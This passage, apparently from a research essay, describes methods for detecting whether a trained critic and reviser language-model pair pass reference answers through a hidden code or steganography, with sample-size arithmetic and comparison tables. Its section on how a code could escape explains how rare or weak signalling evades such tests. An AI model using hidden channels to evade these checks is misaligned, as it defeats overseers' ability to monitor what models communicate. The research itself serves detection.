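A correct guess doesn't make the critique improper, because a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had a model guess answers from people's written explanations without seeing the questions. They estimated that the explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time in a set of questions about how two sentences relate.

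To handle this, they divided explanations into those that gave away the answer and those that did not, measured how much each group helped an observer predict a model's output, and averaged the two results with equal weight. A tester could divide critiques in the same way and compare the trained reviser's gain with the outside readers' gain separately for each group. A large advantage for the reviser would be more suspicious if it appeared on critiques whose answer outsiders can't guess than if it appeared only on critiques that give the answer away.

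*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model asked to use an explanation may ignore it and rely on what it already knows about the task. Similarly, a model asked to guess whether the critic holds the true or the false answer could ignore the critique and solve the problem itself. Giving the critic the false answer half the time also helps here, because a guesser that always picks the true answer will be right only half the time.

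The guess also depends on whether the reader has studied this critic. A newcomer's guesses show what the text conveys openly. A classifier trained on thousands of critiques and their reference answers can find patterns that a newcomer would miss, much as Capone's new executors learned a code from examples. If newcomers guess at chance but the classifier does much better, the wording contains a pattern that isn't obvious. The false-answer test can then show whether the reviser uses it. Both kinds of reader should also guess with the draft in view, in case the code refers to it.

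### Retraining the critic without the answer

Another check is to train a second pair from the same starting models without giving the critic the reference answer. The tester then measures how much more each critic's critiques help its trained reviser than they help outside readers, and compares this difference between the two pairs.

If that advantage was 12 points in the original pair and 2 in the new one, most of it depended on access to the reference answer. If it is still 12 points in the new pair, a channel for the reference answer can't explain it there. The advantage could instead come from tailored advice or from a code for answers that the critic worked out itself.

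The tester would learn much less from a fall in the reviser's overall accuracy, since a critic without the answer also gives worse diagnoses. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* measured the effects of the diagnosis and the answer separately, in a system where the feedback openly contained both a critique and the reference answer. Removing the answer lowered the student's average score on six benchmarks by 0.85 points, while removing the critique lowered it by 5.90. The diagnosis evidently mattered more than the answer there, although that system trained the student to work without feedback later.

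Retraining one pair isn't enough, because chance helps decide when a code forms in the two-answer model, and a new pair might lack one by luck. Training several pairs with the answer and several without it would take a lot of compute, but would show whether the difference is consistent.

### Withholding and replacing critiques

Withholding the critique shows how much the reviser gains from any feedback. Replacing it with another critique sampled for the same problem shows how much of that gain depends on the particular text.

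*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) uses both operations during training. Two to six speakers each see one view of a scene and write a message of up to about 60 words. A listener that sees no images reads the messages and answers a multiple-choice question. Training updates the speakers' shared weights and keeps the listener's weights fixed. The reward R is the probability that the listener gives the correct option.

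With a single shared reward, a speaker whose message contributed nothing gets the same credit as one whose message settled the question. Chaudhuri and Ghosh therefore tried estimating each speaker's contribution in two ways:

removal term = R − R with this speaker's message withheld

substitution credit = R − average R with this speaker's message replaced

They add the removal term, suitably scaled, to the shared credit. For substitution credit, the replacements are messages that the same speaker wrote in other attempts at the same question, and the other speakers' messages stay the same. These are the results on questions that the models couldn't reliably answer without seeing the scene:

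| How training assigned credit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 28.7% |
| Same credit for every speaker | 34.7% |
| Removal credit | 35.2% |
| Substitution credit | 21.9% |

Training with substitution credit made the speakers worse than no training. Removal credit did best, but speakers trained with it wrote messages averaging 108 words, well over the limit, and the ranking of the methods changed with a different model. These results concern which signal is best for training, so they don't show that replacement is a poor diagnostic. Because the listener was frozen, the speakers and listener couldn't have developed a new convention together.

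Withholding the critique is one way to test the pair, but a reviser that gets no critique may conclude that its draft was fine. Chaudhuri and Ghosh point out a similar problem, that withholding a message also changes how many observers the listener thinks there are. The tester should therefore still ask for another attempt, perhaps with "Check your work". This also measures how often the reviser fixes the draft unaided. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models playing students could switch to the correct answer without engaging with the feedback, because they solved the problem again.

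Replacing a critique with another keeps a critique in the prompt but may not remove a code. If the critic has the same reference answer both times, and "check carefully" always means the answer is odd, the replacement will contain the same signal. The reviser will do just as well, and the pair will appear to have no hidden channel. Replacements should therefore also come from a critic with no reference answer, which would not carry the signal unless the critic had solved the problem itself. Any drop in the reviser's performance could then come from losing the hidden signal or the better-informed diagnosis, so outside readers need to be tested on the same replacements. Shuffling critiques between drafts, as Kim and colleagues did, removes both the signal and the diagnosis at once.

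### Testing the reviser on a new problem

If the reviser has learned a method, it should still be able to use it on another problem, where a code for the first answer would be useless. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) builds this difference into the reward for training a mathematics tutor. After the tutor talks with a student model whose weights stay fixed, the student attempts a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. The student can still see its own messages, but "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote.

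The tutor's reward depends on how much better the student does on the variant than before the conversation:

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

If success falls, the gain is the difference. Two further checks, or gates, use a judge model, and the tutor receives a fixed penalty if it says something false or reveals the solution.

Suppose the student first works on the problem with the answer 67. The variant asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 150 are divisible by 2 or by 5. If the tutor explained that numbers counted in both groups must be subtracted once, and the student wrote this down in its own words, the student can calculate 75 + 30 − 15 = 90. A hidden signal that the first answer was odd doesn't help, and the student can no longer see it. In training, a critique that only signals the answer would therefore receive less reward than one that teaches a reusable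 method.

But that pressure may be weak. Macina and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the training of a 4-billion-parameter tutor. The last column shows how often a model that scores teaching preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's.

| Training | Gain on the variant | Tutor hands over the solution | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
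| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Testing on the original problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain hardly changed. Telling no longer earned reward, but it wasn't penalized either, so training did not remove it. Training could likewise fail to remove a code that had already formed. The 13% isn't good evidence that hiding the tutor's words increases telling, because many of that tutor's conversations had empty replies or were cut short. Each row also comes from a single training run.

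A tester could hide the critique from a finished pair, leave the reviser's own revision in view, and pose a variant of the problem. A pair that relies on either a one-off code or openly stated answers should improve on the original problem but hardly at all on the variant. In *AdaTutor* (2026), revealing the answer raised a simulated student's accuracy to 82.5%, but the student scored only 7.5% when tested later without it. The researchers designed that student to keep a separate record of its knowledge, which partly explains the contrast.

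Only the comparison with outside readers can show whether such an answer was hidden or open. A gain on the variant doesn't rule out a code either. If a code tells the reviser that the answer is odd, the reviser might use this to find its mistake, write a correct solution and then reuse the method on the variant.

### How many problems the test needs

Suppose outside readers succeed on 50% of problems and the trained reviser on 55%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If the two readers get separate sets of problems, the number needed in each set, or arm, is:

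n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 1,565.

The test needs fewer problems if both readers get the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If one reader succeeds and the other fails on 15% of the problems, about 460 problems are enough to detect the five-point difference.

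Sampling several revisions per problem also helps. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller. But ten critiques of the same draft don't count as ten independent problems. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make results look more than three times as precise as they are.

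The readers may also differ in how well they do without feedback. If so, the tester has to compare how much each gains from feedback, which involves four success rates instead of two. If all four arms use separate problems, each arm needs about twice as many.

### How a code could escape

A rarely used code could be very hard to find, because halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes. Suppose the pair uses a code on 5% of problems and it raises success on those from 50% to 100%. The average advantage is only 2.5 percentage points, so the unpaired test needs about 6,270 problems per arm. If the pair uses the code on 1% of problems, the test needs about 157,000 per arm.

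A weak code used on every problem is also hard to detect. In the two-answer model, habits of a = b = 0.6 raise success from 50% to 52%, a difference that takes about 9,800 problems per arm to detect. Choosing problems on which the reviser is undecided makes a code easier to find. But if the pair uses the code only on an unusual kind of problem, the test may leave that kind out.

The test could also miss a channel by measuring the wrong information. When Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words but not the numbers in worked solutions, the gap between the readers stayed small when they looked for the answers but rose sharply when they looked for inserted remarks about being evaluated. A critic might likewise use a code to show the reviser which hidden checks a program must pass, and a test based only on final answers could miss it.

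Anwar and colleagues note that in earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, a model first learned to signal through tone, which any capable reader could use, and switched to a private code only after substantially more training. A negative result halfway through training therefore doesn't rule out a hidden channel in the finished pair, so testers should repeat the test on the version people will use.

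The table shows the expected result of each test under four explanations for a critique's success. It includes reviser swaps, which help show who can read the signal, and paraphrasing, which helps show whether the signal lies in the wording. Most tests can't distinguish a private convention from steganography, because both help the trained reviser more than outsiders. The training record is better for telling them apart, because it shows whether training penalised open leakage.

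| Test | Open leakage | Honest tailoring | Private convention | Steganography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, all critiques | All readers move towards it | The reviser may move further than outsiders | Mainly the reviser moves | Mainly the reviser moves |
| False answer, matched critiques | Stated answers drop out | Little or no pull on anyone | Only the reviser moves | Only the reviser moves |
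| Newcomer guesses the answer | Usually succeeds | Succeeds as far as the advice itself allows | Does no better than the visible advice allows | Does no better than the visible advice allows |
| Trained classifier guesses the answer | Succeeds | Does little better than a newcomer | Often finds the pattern | May fail if the code is complex |
| Critic retrained without the answer | Leaks only what it can solve | Most of the reviser's advantage remains | The advantage shrinks | The advantage shrinks |
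| Critique withheld | Large loss | Loss of useful advice | Loss of advice and code | Loss of advice and code |
| Replaced by one written with the same answer | Little loss if both state the answer | Some loss if the advice differs | Little loss if both carry the code | Little loss if both carry the message |
| New variant, critique hidden | Little gain from a bare answer | Gain if the advice taught a method | Little gain from the code | Little gain from the message |
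| Revisers swapped between pairs | Little loss | Some loss | Large loss unless both pairs share the code | Large loss unless both pairs share the code |
| Critique paraphrased | Little loss if the answer survives | Some loss of detail or familiar style | Loss if the code is in the wording | Loss if the code is in the wording |
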